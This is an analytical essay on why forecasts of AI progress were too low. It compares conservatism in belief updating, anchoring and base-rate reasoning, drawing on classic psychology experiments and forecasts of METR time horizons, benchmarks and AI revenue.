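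Merely being asked to update seems to weaken what people believed before. Griffin and Tversky gave people a prior of 90% in favour of one hypothesis and a sample of ten that mildly supported it. The probability should have risen to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. In an experiment by Troutman and Shanteau, the average probability people gave fell from 69.9% to 66.9% after a draw in which the experimenter took out no beads.

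One answer isn't enough to tell which error a person made. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* explains that a small revision could mean that the person underused the evidence, or that their prior was stronger than the experimenter assumed.

### When people over-react

The experiments described so far used the same bag throughout, but Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, let the source of the draws change. Forty people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw ten balls, one at a time. The computer started with a mostly red urn and, before each draw, might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each ball, people estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch, and were paid for accuracy.

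Massey and Wu tested 12 conditions, combining three mixes, from 60–40 to 90–10, with four switching probabilities, from 2% to 20%. In 11 of them, the typical person under-reacted to blue balls. The shortfall was largest when the balls were informative and switches were common. In that condition, a blue ball should have raised the median probability by 23 points but raised it by about 12.

The participants hardly adjusted to the conditions they were in. Multiplying Massey and Wu's estimates by the true switching probabilities gives the chance of a switch that people acted on:

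| True chance of a switch before each ball | Chance that people acted on |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 10% |

They also treated the weakest balls as 1.8 times as informative as they were, measured in log odds, and the strongest as 0.8 times as informative. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people attend much more to the signal than to the system that produced it. As a result, people under-react relatively more when signals are precise and change is frequent, and over-react relatively more when signals are noisy and conditions are stable.

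Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found a similar pattern without any switching. People made too much of weak evidence in abstract experiments, a more realistic experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets. The paper's explanation is that people know which way to update but are unsure how far.

For example, suppose someone thinks that news typically doubles the odds, and their estimate of each new item's likelihood ratio falls halfway, on a log scale, between 2 and the true ratio. If they start at 50%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should take them to 52%, but they go to 60%. From the same starting point, evidence with a ratio of 20 should take them to 95%, but they stop at 86%. The same habit makes them over-update on weak evidence and under-update on strong evidence.

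Whether people under-react also depends on what they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked some questions about the underlying state and others about future outcomes. People under-reacted when they inferred the state and over-reacted when they forecast the outcome. With the bags of chips, the two questions would be "which bag is this?" and "will the next chip be red?" After one red chip, the right answers are 70% and 58%. Someone who answers 60% to both has under-reacted on the first and over-reacted on the second. The two answers are also inconsistent, since someone who is 60% sure of the bag should give the next chip a 54% chance of being red.

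*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) models people with limited attention and processing capacity, and predicts that they over-react in complex environments and when signals are noisy. The classic experiments used bags of chips, which are about as simple as an environment can be, so they may have tested people where conservatism was most likely.

### What this predicts for someone watching AI

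Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% on whether AI progress is fast, and five independent results arrive over time, each of which should double the odds that it is. The probability should reach 97%. In Benjamin's step-by-step averages, people use 53% of each new result and keep 88% of their earlier log odds, so the forecaster would reach only 81%. After ten results, the forecaster would be at 90% instead of 99.9%. More results of the same strength would never raise the probability above about 96%, because near that level the log odds lost at each step cancel out what the new result adds.

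Such a forecaster would keep revising in the same direction, as the survey averages have. But base-rate neglect also predicts that forecasts will move back and forth. Older evidence loses weight, so the latest release counts for too much, and a disappointing one pushes the forecast back. The reversals by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt look much like this.

Massey and Wu's results suggest that people will under-react most to changes in the trend itself. For example, the LEAP panel's time-horizon forecast stayed on the old trend after METR had reported a faster one. The results also suggest that people will over-react to weak evidence, such as one impressive demonstration or one disappointing model. Both predictions fit the record, as far as such a short one allows a comparison.

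The finding on sample size suggests that people would be about as convinced by six surprising results out of ten as by sixty out of a hundred. Someone who has seen AI set records for years may treat each new one as more of the same. If people misread contrary evidence as often as the students in Rotterdam did, sceptics and enthusiasts could read the same announcement and each become more confident in their own view.

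The gap between inference and forecasting is the experimental result that fits AI forecasts least well. Organisers mostly ask forecasters to predict future outcomes, such as next year's best score, and Fan and colleagues found that people over-react on such questions. Yet the benchmark forecasts were mostly too low after years of rising scores. Forecasters who started from a low enough level could have over-reacted and still ended up too low, but then conservatism would not be the cause.

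### What does not carry over

An experimenter can tell people that the bag is 70% red, but nobody can tell a forecaster how probable a 60% score on a new benchmark would be if progress were fast. The students in Michigan were wrong to act as if they didn't believe the experimenter, who was telling the truth. But some disbelief is sensible when a company announces a record on a test that its engineers may have trained the model for, so a conservative forecaster may end up close to the right answer by accident.

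The chips were also independent draws, whereas a handful of models produce most benchmark records. In the 1970s the statisticians Winkler and Murphy suggested that people in the laboratory were applying a habit that works in ordinary life, where one observation often resembles the next and twelve of them therefore provide less evidence than twelve independent ones. Benjamin is doubtful, partly because nobody has shown what real-world processes are typically like and partly because people also misjudge coin flips, which everyone understands. Even so, the habit would be right for AI benchmarks. Someone who treats ten new records by one model as little more than one observation isn't making the mistake that Edwards's students made.

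AI forecasters also lack a fixed list of hypotheses. The students knew that the bag was one of two, but a forecaster has to imagine the possible rates of progress, and updating can only move probability among the rates they have imagined. Massey and Wu's participants even knew the chance that the urn would change, whereas no one knows the chance that AI progress will speed up next year.

Participants also learned after every ten-ball round whether and when the switch had happened. Someone making a forecast about 2040 won't get that kind of feedback for over a decade.

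Finally, most participants were students doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or so. Evidence from experienced forecasters is mixed. The betting and financial markets that Augenblick and colleagues studied also overreacted to weak signals. But the geopolitical forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's study revised their forecasts too much overall, unlike Edwards's students, who revised too little.

### How much of the misses could conservatism explain?

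We can make a rough estimate from the LEAP panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon. The horizon would have reached about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 at the old rate of growth, and about 7.5 hours at the new rate. Suppose METR's data multiplied the odds of the new rate over the old one by ten. The table shows the average of these two horizons, weighted by the probabilities a forecaster would reach by using all of that evidence, 53% of it or 20% of it.

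| Initial probability of the faster rate | All the evidence | 53% of it | 20% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 hours | 6.6 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 10% | 5.6 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.0 hours |

The experts' actual median was 3.4 hours, the same as the old trend. Conservatism would account for 15% to 33% of the gap between 3.4 hours and the correct forecast for a forecaster who started at 50%, and about half to 72% for one who started at 10%. The factor of ten is a guess, and weaker evidence would make the whole gap smaller. In every case, even the most conservative forecaster in the table would have gone above 3.4 hours.

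A median that stays on the old trend looks more like no updating. If half the panel behaved like the people in Coutts's experiment who never updated, the median would barely change. Those panellists might have seen METR's new data and given it no weight. They might also not have seen it, in which case the cause would be slow news, not conservatism.

Conservatism can explain even less of the miss on MATH in 2022, when the score rose by 2.6 in log odds instead of the expected 0.7. Suppose the fastest progress the forecasters had seriously considered was a rise of 1.4, twice what they expected. Then better use of the evidence could have closed at most 0.7 of the 1.9 gap between their forecast and the result, even if it had made them certain of that rise.

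The 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave AI of winning an Olympiad gold medal doesn't look like the laboratory effect either. People who start at 50% and use too little of the evidence end up too close to 50%. To reach 2.3%, the superforecasters must have been confident that AI would fail, either from the start or because they gave heavy weight to other evidence, such as how rarely such things had happened before.

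Conservatism could therefore explain a substantial part of the slow drift in long-range group forecasts, where evidence builds up over years. It probably explains less than half of the misses on benchmarks, and much of the rest depends on the numbers forecasters started from.

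## Does anchoring on familiar numbers explain it?

Conservatism is about how far people update, but a forecast also depends on where they start. Anchoring means starting from an available number and adjusting too little. AI forecasters have several such numbers, including last year's best score and the seven-month doubling time that METR published in March 2025.

### The wheel of fortune

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. An experimenter first spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of them. The participants said whether the true percentage was above or below the number on the wheel, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw a 10 gave a median of 25%, and those who saw a 65 gave a median of 45%. Dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors shows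 how strong the effect was:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

A value of 0 would mean that people ignored the wheel, and a value of 1 would mean that their estimates shifted as much as the wheel's number did. They had watched the wheel produce the number, so they had no reason to treat it as information. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward by too little.

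Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain why people's ranges are too narrow. Someone setting the ends of a range tends to start from a best guess and adjust too little. Ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time missed it about 30% of the time.

### Numbers from others and numbers from memory

The experimenter supplied the wheel's number, but the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied anchors that people supply themselves. When asked what year George Washington became president, many Americans think of 1776, know it is too early, and move forward until they reach a year that seems plausible. They tend to stop near the early edge of the plausible years, short of the right answer, 1789.

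The difference matters because extra effort helps with only one kind of anchor. Epley and Gilovich (2005, *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*) found that paying people for accuracy moved them further from anchors they had come up with themselves, but not from anchors an experimenter supplied. Other psychologists, including Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, think a supplied number works mostly through memory. Someone who wonders whether the answer could be 65% recalls facts that fit a high answer, then bases the estimate on them.

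AI forecasters encounter both kinds of anchor. A survey supplies one when it prints the current best score, and forecasters supply their own when they remember that time horizons double every seven months. If the remembered number is the problem, spending a few minutes with the published data should help.

### Exponential growth bias

Forecasters can also go wrong by picturing compounding growth as nearly a straight line, an error psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, described as yearly values of a pollution index, and asked them to predict a later value. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years after the last one the index would be about 22,000. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the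 correct figure, and the error was larger when growth was faster.

Economists sometimes describe the bias with one number, θ, which shrinks the exponent:

perceived growth = (1 + growth rate)^((1 − θ) × time)

A person with θ at zero compounds correctly, but a person with θ at one half estimates the pollution index at 1,800, about 8% of the right answer.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found the same error in American households' answers about loans. Suppose a shop lends $1,000 and the customer repays $100 a month for a year. The loan seems to charge 20%, but the annual rate is about 35%, because the customer owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. More biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for income and other differences.

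Exponential growth bias and anchoring on an old rate can produce identical forecasts. A person who knows that something doubles every four months, but whose exponential growth bias is θ = 0.43, will forecast as if it doubled every seven. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing how the person calculated the forecast.

### Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra has published the sum behind the January 2026 forecast. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of about 5 hours, and the result for the end of the year depends on the doubling time *T*:

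horizon = 5 hours × 2^(time elapsed / T)

The table gives the result for five doubling times that were public or that anyone could have calculated from public data. Cotra counted from the beginning of January but later noticed that the count should have started on 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released the model.

| Doubling time | Basis | Counting from 1 January | Counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
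| 212 days | Average for 2019 to 2025 | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 6 months | Cotra's rule of thumb | 20 hours | 23 hours |
| 135 days | 2025, as estimated that August | 33 hours | 39 hours |
| 118 days | Since 2024, as estimated in March 2025 | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 3.5 months | The whole of 2025 | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra rounded the seven-month doubling time to "two doublings a year", got 20 hours, and raised it to 24 in case growth had sped up. But with the right starting date, the rule of thumb alone gives 23 hours. So the increase mostly made up for the month that the wrong starting date left out, and added little for faster growth.

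Cotra says the 2025 pace "wasn't salient to me compared to the rule of thumb", and did not work out the 43-hour figure until March, although it needed only a number from METR's first paper. Cotra's account describes anchoring on a remembered number. Exponential growth bias doesn't explain the error, because Cotra compounded. In METR's data the best horizon rose from 60 minutes in February 2025 to 320 in November, and a straight line through those two points reaches only about 12 hours by the end of 2026.

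Still, 24 hours is also roughly what someone might choose after weighing the two rates fairly. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 16 and 43 hours is 26. Todd, whose early forecasts were also too low, describes doing something similar. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who chooses a number between the predictions of two plausible hypotheses hasn't made a mistake, even if one of them soon proves right.

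The 80th percentile is harder to defend. Cotra put it at about 40 hours, which leaves a one-in-five chance of anything longer, but the 118-day doubling time gives 43. Cotra reports having taken that rate "pretty seriously". If that means giving it a one-in-three chance, then the chance of about 43 hours or more should have been at least one in three. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's explanation that people's ranges are too narrow because they start from a best guess and adjust too little.

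Uncertainty about the starting value doesn't justify the forecast. A week after Cotra's post, METR (2026) published a note on the limits of time horizons, whose author had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. After a year, those starting values would grow to 12 to 21 hours at the old rate, or 30 to 55 hours at the 118-day rate. Cotra's median falls between these two ranges.

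The choice of growth rate matters because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found in October 2026. The best models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, so growth rates that include those years may overstate progress. Growth in 2025 was the fastest of all and happened entirely above that range. This analysis was not available in January, but it supports Cotra's later view that the previous year was a better guide than the previous seven.

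### From 24 hours to 100

By March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 in late December requires doubling every three and a half months, the 2025 pace.

The new reading alone can't have justified that. By early February, 5 hours would have grown to about 6.6 hours at two doublings a year, or about 8 hours at the 2025 pace. Both are well inside METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the lower half of that interval is a fair guide to the measurement error, a reading of 12 hours was less than twice as probable under the faster rate as under the slower one.

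Most of the revision came from redoing the January calculation. Replacing the rule of thumb with the 2025 rate and correcting the date would have raised the forecast from 24 hours to 68, nearly three quarters of the way to 100 on a logarithmic scale. Cotra also had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's longest tasks at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. But a forecaster who had set aside the familiar rate in January could have made most of the revision before any of this happened, so anchoring explains Cotra's case better than slow updating does.

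### The LEAP panel's 3.4 hours

The LEAP panellists have not explained their forecasts in such detail, so we have to infer their reasoning from the numbers. They were forecasting METR's 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, 255 days before the end of the year. Dividing 255 days by the number of doublings in each forecast gives its implied doubling time.

| Forecast from | Horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
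|---|---|---|
| Public, median | 3 hours | 255 days |
| Experts, median | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| Todd | 6 hours | 128 days |

The experts and superforecasters ended up on either side of 212 days, the doubling time in METR's first paper. A doubling every four months would have given a horizon of 6.4 hours. The doubling times come from 50% horizons, but METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

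The old seven-month doubling time was still in circulation when the panel answered. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 announcement of the larger task suite, describes growth over 2025 as consistent with the historical trend and gives the doubling time since 2019 as 196 days, the same as before. Further down, it gives shorter doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth from 1.5 hours at these three rates gives 3.7, 5.8 and 11 hours. A panellist who read only the opening paragraphs would have come away with the seven-month figure, while Todd's 6 hours is close to the 5.8 hours implied by growth since 2023.

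But a panellist could have reached 3.4 hours without thinking about the seven-month figure. Someone who knew the horizon was doubling every four months might still have projected its growth as a straight line. Continuing the previous four months' growth of 0.75 hours at the same pace gives 3.1 hours by the end of the year, and using the steeper slope at the moment of the survey gives 3.7. The experts' median is midway between the two. Exponential growth bias therefore fits the panel's answer about as well as an old doubling time does, and so would a hunch that the horizon would roughly double.

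The panel's longer forecast helps choose between these explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Someone who expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and then applied the seven-month doubling time would have said September 2027. A straight line from 1.5 hours through 3.4 reaches 8 hours in about September 2028. The superforecasters' date is close to that, and the experts' is later. The experts' two medians imply that the horizon would take at least two and a half years to double after the end of 2026.

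Few panellists can therefore have applied a seven-month doubling throughout. They may have expected growth to slow, for instance because companies would run short of computing power, or doubted that METR would keep publishing comparable figures. Or they may have answered each question by feel, in which case their errors should grow the further ahead they forecast, as happens when people extend a series of numbers. The medians are consistent with all of these possibilities, and a median may not reflect any one person's reasoning.

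### Out-of-date revenue figures

The AI Digest survey included an anchor, a figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, a total of $6.4 billion.

The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the printed figure. If the respondents had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion, closing 40% of the gap to the actual $30.4 billion. Epoch AI's own correction is smaller, at $19.2 billion, because it assumes threefold growth, the top of the range that many respondents had in mind. On either calculation, most of the miss comes from underestimating growth, which was actually about 4.8-fold.

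Cotra took part in that survey and made the same error. In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra first suspected a misreading of the question, because the $17 billion forecast was very close to the three companies' total revenue over 2025. Cotra then concluded that the forecast came from multiplying the survey's baseline by a growth factor that seemed right. That factor was about 3.8. Applying it to $6.4 billion would have given $24 billion, which closes a little over half of the gap between the forecast and the result.

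It's debatable whether this counts as anchoring. The people who watched the wheel knew its number was worthless, but the survey's respondents got their figure from the organisers and had good reason to trust it. Multiplying a wrong number by a sensible factor is sound reasoning from bad data. The growth factor looks more like an anchor, because respondents took it from their memory of earlier years and adjusted it too little.

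Cotra's forecast of AI revenue for December 2026 may show the same thing. Cotra predicted $110 billion, up from $30.5 billion, and described this as about fivefold growth, but it is 3.6-fold. Fivefold growth, which Cotra meant to use, would have given about $150 billion. The published forecast better fits the three- to fourfold annual growth that Cotra had heard about elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion by July.

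### Evidence against anchoring

All these calculations are consistent with anchoring, but they do not prove it. They show which rate or starting figure would reproduce a forecast, but a forecaster could have reached the same number by other reasoning. Some forecasts also don't fit the anchoring explanation.

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case against anchoring. The AI Digest organisers updated the printed score from 55% to 72% several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents reasoned from the old number. Anchoring on a score that was too low should have made forecasts too low, yet the median forecast was 7 points too high. Cotra's forecasts for that survey, registered in December 2024, were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, although all of them came with a current score to start from. Greenblatt also overestimated progress in 2025, having thought an eight-hour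 horizon by August plausible when the old trend pointed to far less.

Other misses had no obvious anchor. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold weren't adjusting a printed score or extending a doubling time. The same is true of the AI researchers whose median date for AI to solve a famous unsolved problem was about 2054. If the fact that AI had never done these things counted as an anchor at zero, almost any low forecast would count as anchored.

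An old rate may have distorted Cotra's 24-hour time-horizon forecast, but not every forecast in that January post relied on one. The post also forecast a score of 169 for the end of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The best score was 154 and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, so this forecast extended the latest trend.

Anchoring can explain the FrontierMath forecasts too easily. The best score was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened and 24% after OpenAI announced o3. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median of those made after it was about 10% above. The announcement was real news, so people were right to raise their forecasts, though Epoch AI's review suggests that forecasters, including its author, slightly over-updated on it. The rise therefore doesn't show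 that they were just following the latest number, as people did with the wheel. If the low forecasts count as anchored on 2% and the high ones as anchored on 24%, no result could have counted against the theory.

The survey's ranges give a fairer test, because anchoring predicts in advance that they will be too narrow. Between 111 and 149 respondents gave 80% ranges for each question. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result, about what an unbiased group would achieve. On revenue, only 58% did. If anchoring had a large effect in this survey, it was probably on the revenue question, where the printed figure was out of date and respondents relied on memory for the growth rate.

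The wording of a question may also matter. In *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, traders put about 70% of the probability on a doubling time under four and a half months and only 5% on one above seven months. The LEAP panel was asked for a number of hours instead of a rate, and its answer implies a slow rate. One would expect this difference if people know the rate but compound it badly. However, the traders and the panellists were different people, and traders could change their bets after METR published faster results.

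LEAP could test for anchoring by showing half its panellists METR's 196-day doubling time and the other half the 89-day figure, then asking everyone to forecast the horizon in hours. Comparing the two groups' forecasts would measure the effect, as it does with Tversky and Kahneman's figures. A third group could see the 89-day figure with the projected hours already worked out. If its forecasts were much higher than those of people who had seen only the 89-day figure, the problem would be that people have difficulty compounding the rate.

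## Were low forecasts a reasonable use of base rates?

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. Careful forecasters usually start from a base rate and move away only when they have a reason to. If most bold predictions about new technology have come true late, these forecasters should expect the next one to come true late too, and they will seem slow to update whenever a technology arrives early. Some of the low forecasts of AI progress may have come from people who reasoned well about what turned out to be an unusual few years.

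### Decades of AI predictions that came true late

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, thought that a well-chosen group of scientists could make a significant advance on its main problems in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the workshop as a case study. In 1958 the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. Disappointed governments and companies withdrew much of their AI funding twice, in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, in periods that researchers call AI winters.

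Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from the 1950s. The dates given in 15 of them had already passed, and all 15 were wrong. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. They also concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how each person had argued for one showing who was an expert. The clustering mostly remained after the correction, with 36% of all the predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead.

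Someone who knew this history had good reason to distrust a confident early date. But the 15 failures can't show that predictions were too optimistic on the whole. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so a prediction of 1990 had already failed by then, while a prediction of 2100 could not yet have been shown wrong. In recent scorecards, the failures tend to be predictions of dates that were too late.

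Questions with fixed dates are better evidence, and until about 2022 their results gave forecasters no reason to expect faster AI progress than they already did. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. Another 34 questions from 2019 and 2020 showed no bias either way. The milestone forecasts that AI researchers made in 2016 also looked about right, according to both Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* and Rethink Priorities. Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament would have found little in this record to suggest that cautious forecasts of AI progress were a mistake.

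### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The same tournament shows where that caution paid off. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the median forecasts for two climate technologies with the figures for 2024:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ that machines removed from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

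Both groups expected far too much progress on hydrogen and carbon removal, but the superforecasters were closer on both. For carbon removal they were off by a factor of 32, and the experts by a factor of 60. The experts expected more from new technology in AI as well, which made them more accurate on the AI questions. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, as you would expect if the superforecasters were applying a general rule that new technologies arrive later than specialists think.

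Two climate questions are a small sample, and the comparison is loose, since a hydrogen plant needs land, permits and customers, unlike a better test score. The cautious rule has held up better where AI has to spread through workplaces. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Revenue is the exception, because AI companies' customers spent more, and sooner, than nearly all forecasters expected.

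### Would the fast trend last?

Fast trends also tend to slow down, and in early 2026 there were specific reasons to expect AI progress to do so. The post *METR Time Horizons*, which announced growth of tenfold a year, also argued that growth would probably fall back to the old rate in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent progress seemed to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. A company could multiply this training cheaply while it took up a small part of the computing budget, but once it took up a large part, each further tenfold increase would cost nearly ten times the whole budget. Two fast years would still have left time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, so forecasters could expect a slowdown without dismissing the recent growth.

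Readers of the post noticed that the 80% horizons of recent models lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, without the jump seen in the 50% horizons. Some METR staff also suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

Part of the measured speed-up came from METR's choice of tasks. With its original tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days (interval 129 to 211) for models released since 2023. With the larger suite of January 2026, the estimate fell to 131 days (interval 107 to 161). Two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter on the new suite, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. METR attributed the change to new tasks of slightly different difficulty.

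These intervals help date when the old trend became hard to defend. The long-run doubling time of 196 days is inside the first interval and well outside the second. Until January 2026, a forecaster could say that the data since 2023 were compatible with the old rate. After that, keeping the old rate meant expecting a slowdown that hadn't begun. No exponential lasts forever, but we can't infer from that when this one will end. METR has declined to fit an S-shaped curve to the horizons because the data show no slowing, and small differences in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings.

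The slowdown had not happened by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's latest update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and says models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

### Halfway between two trends

Todd's habit of placing forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one shows how this kind of doubt turned into low numbers.

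Take a forecaster who starts from a 50% horizon of 5 hours and wants the figure a year later. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, the answer is:

horizon after a year = 5 hours × 2^(12 / T)

A seven-month doubling time gives 16 hours, and a four-month one gives 40. A forecaster who thinks the two rates equally likely, and is equally unsure of the exact figure under each, should put the median at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

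√(16.4 × 40) ≈ 26 hours

An anchored forecaster is convinced that the four-month rate is right but starts from the familiar 16 hours and makes only half the adjustment, counted in doublings. That person would also forecast 26 hours. So would a conservative forecaster, who has seen enough evidence to be nearly certain of the faster rate but has raised its probability only to 50%. Cotra's actual forecast was 24 hours. We can't tell from a single forecast which of these people made it.

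The forecaster's range gives a little more evidence. Someone evenly split between 16 and 40 hours needs a range wide enough to cover both, while an anchored forecaster has no such need. If each rate's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, the middle 60% of the combined forecast runs from about 15 to 45 hours. Cotra's range was 15 to 40 hours, which is nearly as wide as it should be for someone evenly split, though its upper end is a little low.

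Todd attributes only some of the misses to splitting the difference. Todd also hadn't appreciated that, on a steady exponential, a rise in score from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Base rates don't justify this arithmetic error. Todd also gave too little weight to further acceleration, which a forecast midway between two known trends leaves out.

### How far the weights should have moved

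Splitting the difference is reasonable only while the evidence is evenly balanced. Each new reading of the time horizon should shift weight towards the trend that predicted it better. If readings have a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, the likelihood ratio in favour of the faster trend is:

likelihood ratio = exp[(s² − f²) / (2 × 0.6²)]

Here *s* is the distance in doublings between the reading and the slow trend's prediction, and *f* is the distance from the fast trend's prediction. The 0.6 is a standard deviation taken from METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval's lower end is 1.2 doublings below the estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard deviations each way.

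Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had the 5-hour horizon. The slow trend predicted 6.4 hours, the fast trend predicted 7.7, and METR measured 12. The likelihood ratio favoring the fast trend is only 1.8, because the two predictions were still close. By 8 May, when METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, the trends predicted 8.5 and 12.8 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on METR's results, lists the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, which makes the ratio 2.7. By late November the predictions were 16 and 39 hours, and the ratio for a work-week horizon of about 40 hours is about 10.

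The table shows how the probability of the faster trend should have risen, depending on where the forecaster started.

| Probability at the start | After Opus 4.6 | After Mythos Preview | After the November update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 83% | 98% |
| 20% | 31% | 54% | 92% |
| 10% | 16% | 35% | 84% |

One surprise therefore justified only a modest revision. A forecaster who began at 26 hours should have moved to 29 after Opus 4.6 and to 34 after Mythos Preview, weighting the two trends by their new probabilities. Caution is much harder to defend after the second surprise. To think in May that the slow trend was still at least as likely as the fast one, a forecaster had to have started with a probability of 17% or lower for the fast trend. To think so in November, the starting probability had to be about 2% or lower. METR's interval for recent growth already excluded the old rate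 in January, so starting as low as 17% required a strong argument that growth would soon slow, and starting at 2% required near certainty that it would.

These figures are rough. They treat the 5-hour starting point as exact and the errors as independent, although the first three readings came from the same tasks. The November figure comes from a journalist's account of results on a new set of tasks. ErnestScribbler's possible systematic error of 2.3 times matters less here, because it would shift the starting point and the later readings by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged.

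Measured provisionally against the work-week figure of 40 hours, Cotra's January median of 24 hours was about 0.7 doublings too low. The March guess of over 100 hours was at least 1.3 doublings too high, so unless newer models have gone much further, it missed by more than the January forecast did. A forecaster who strictly followed the weights would have said 34 hours in May, which is closer than either. This was partly luck, because the strict method allows for no rate faster than one doubling every four months, and the February and May readings were both above that line.

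The same arithmetic makes the LEAP panel's forecast harder to justify. An even split between the two trends gives an 80% horizon of 4.7 hours at the end of 2026, but the median expert said 3.4, which is what the old trend gives alone. That expert gave no weight to the faster trend, unless they thought growth was about as likely to fall below the old rate as to stay above it. Base rates can explain Todd's early forecasts and perhaps Cotra's, but explaining the panel's forecast requires a more pessimistic view or a different cause.

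### Telling the three explanations apart

Conservatism, anchoring and base rates imply different behaviour over a series of forecasts, even where they agree on one.

The explanations differ over how quickly the misses should shrink. A forecaster who has good reasons to split the difference should be close to the right trend within about a year, as the table of weights shows. An anchored forecaster improves as soon as they recalculate from the current rate, while a conservative one improves gradually. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting better afterwards. Todd's forecast of a 6-hour 80% horizon, with a range of 5 to 9, looks good. If 50% horizons are four to eight times as long as 80% horizons, a 50% horizon of one work week corresponds to an 80% horizon of 5 to 10 hours. But someone who had just stopped anchoring would show the same rapid improvement.

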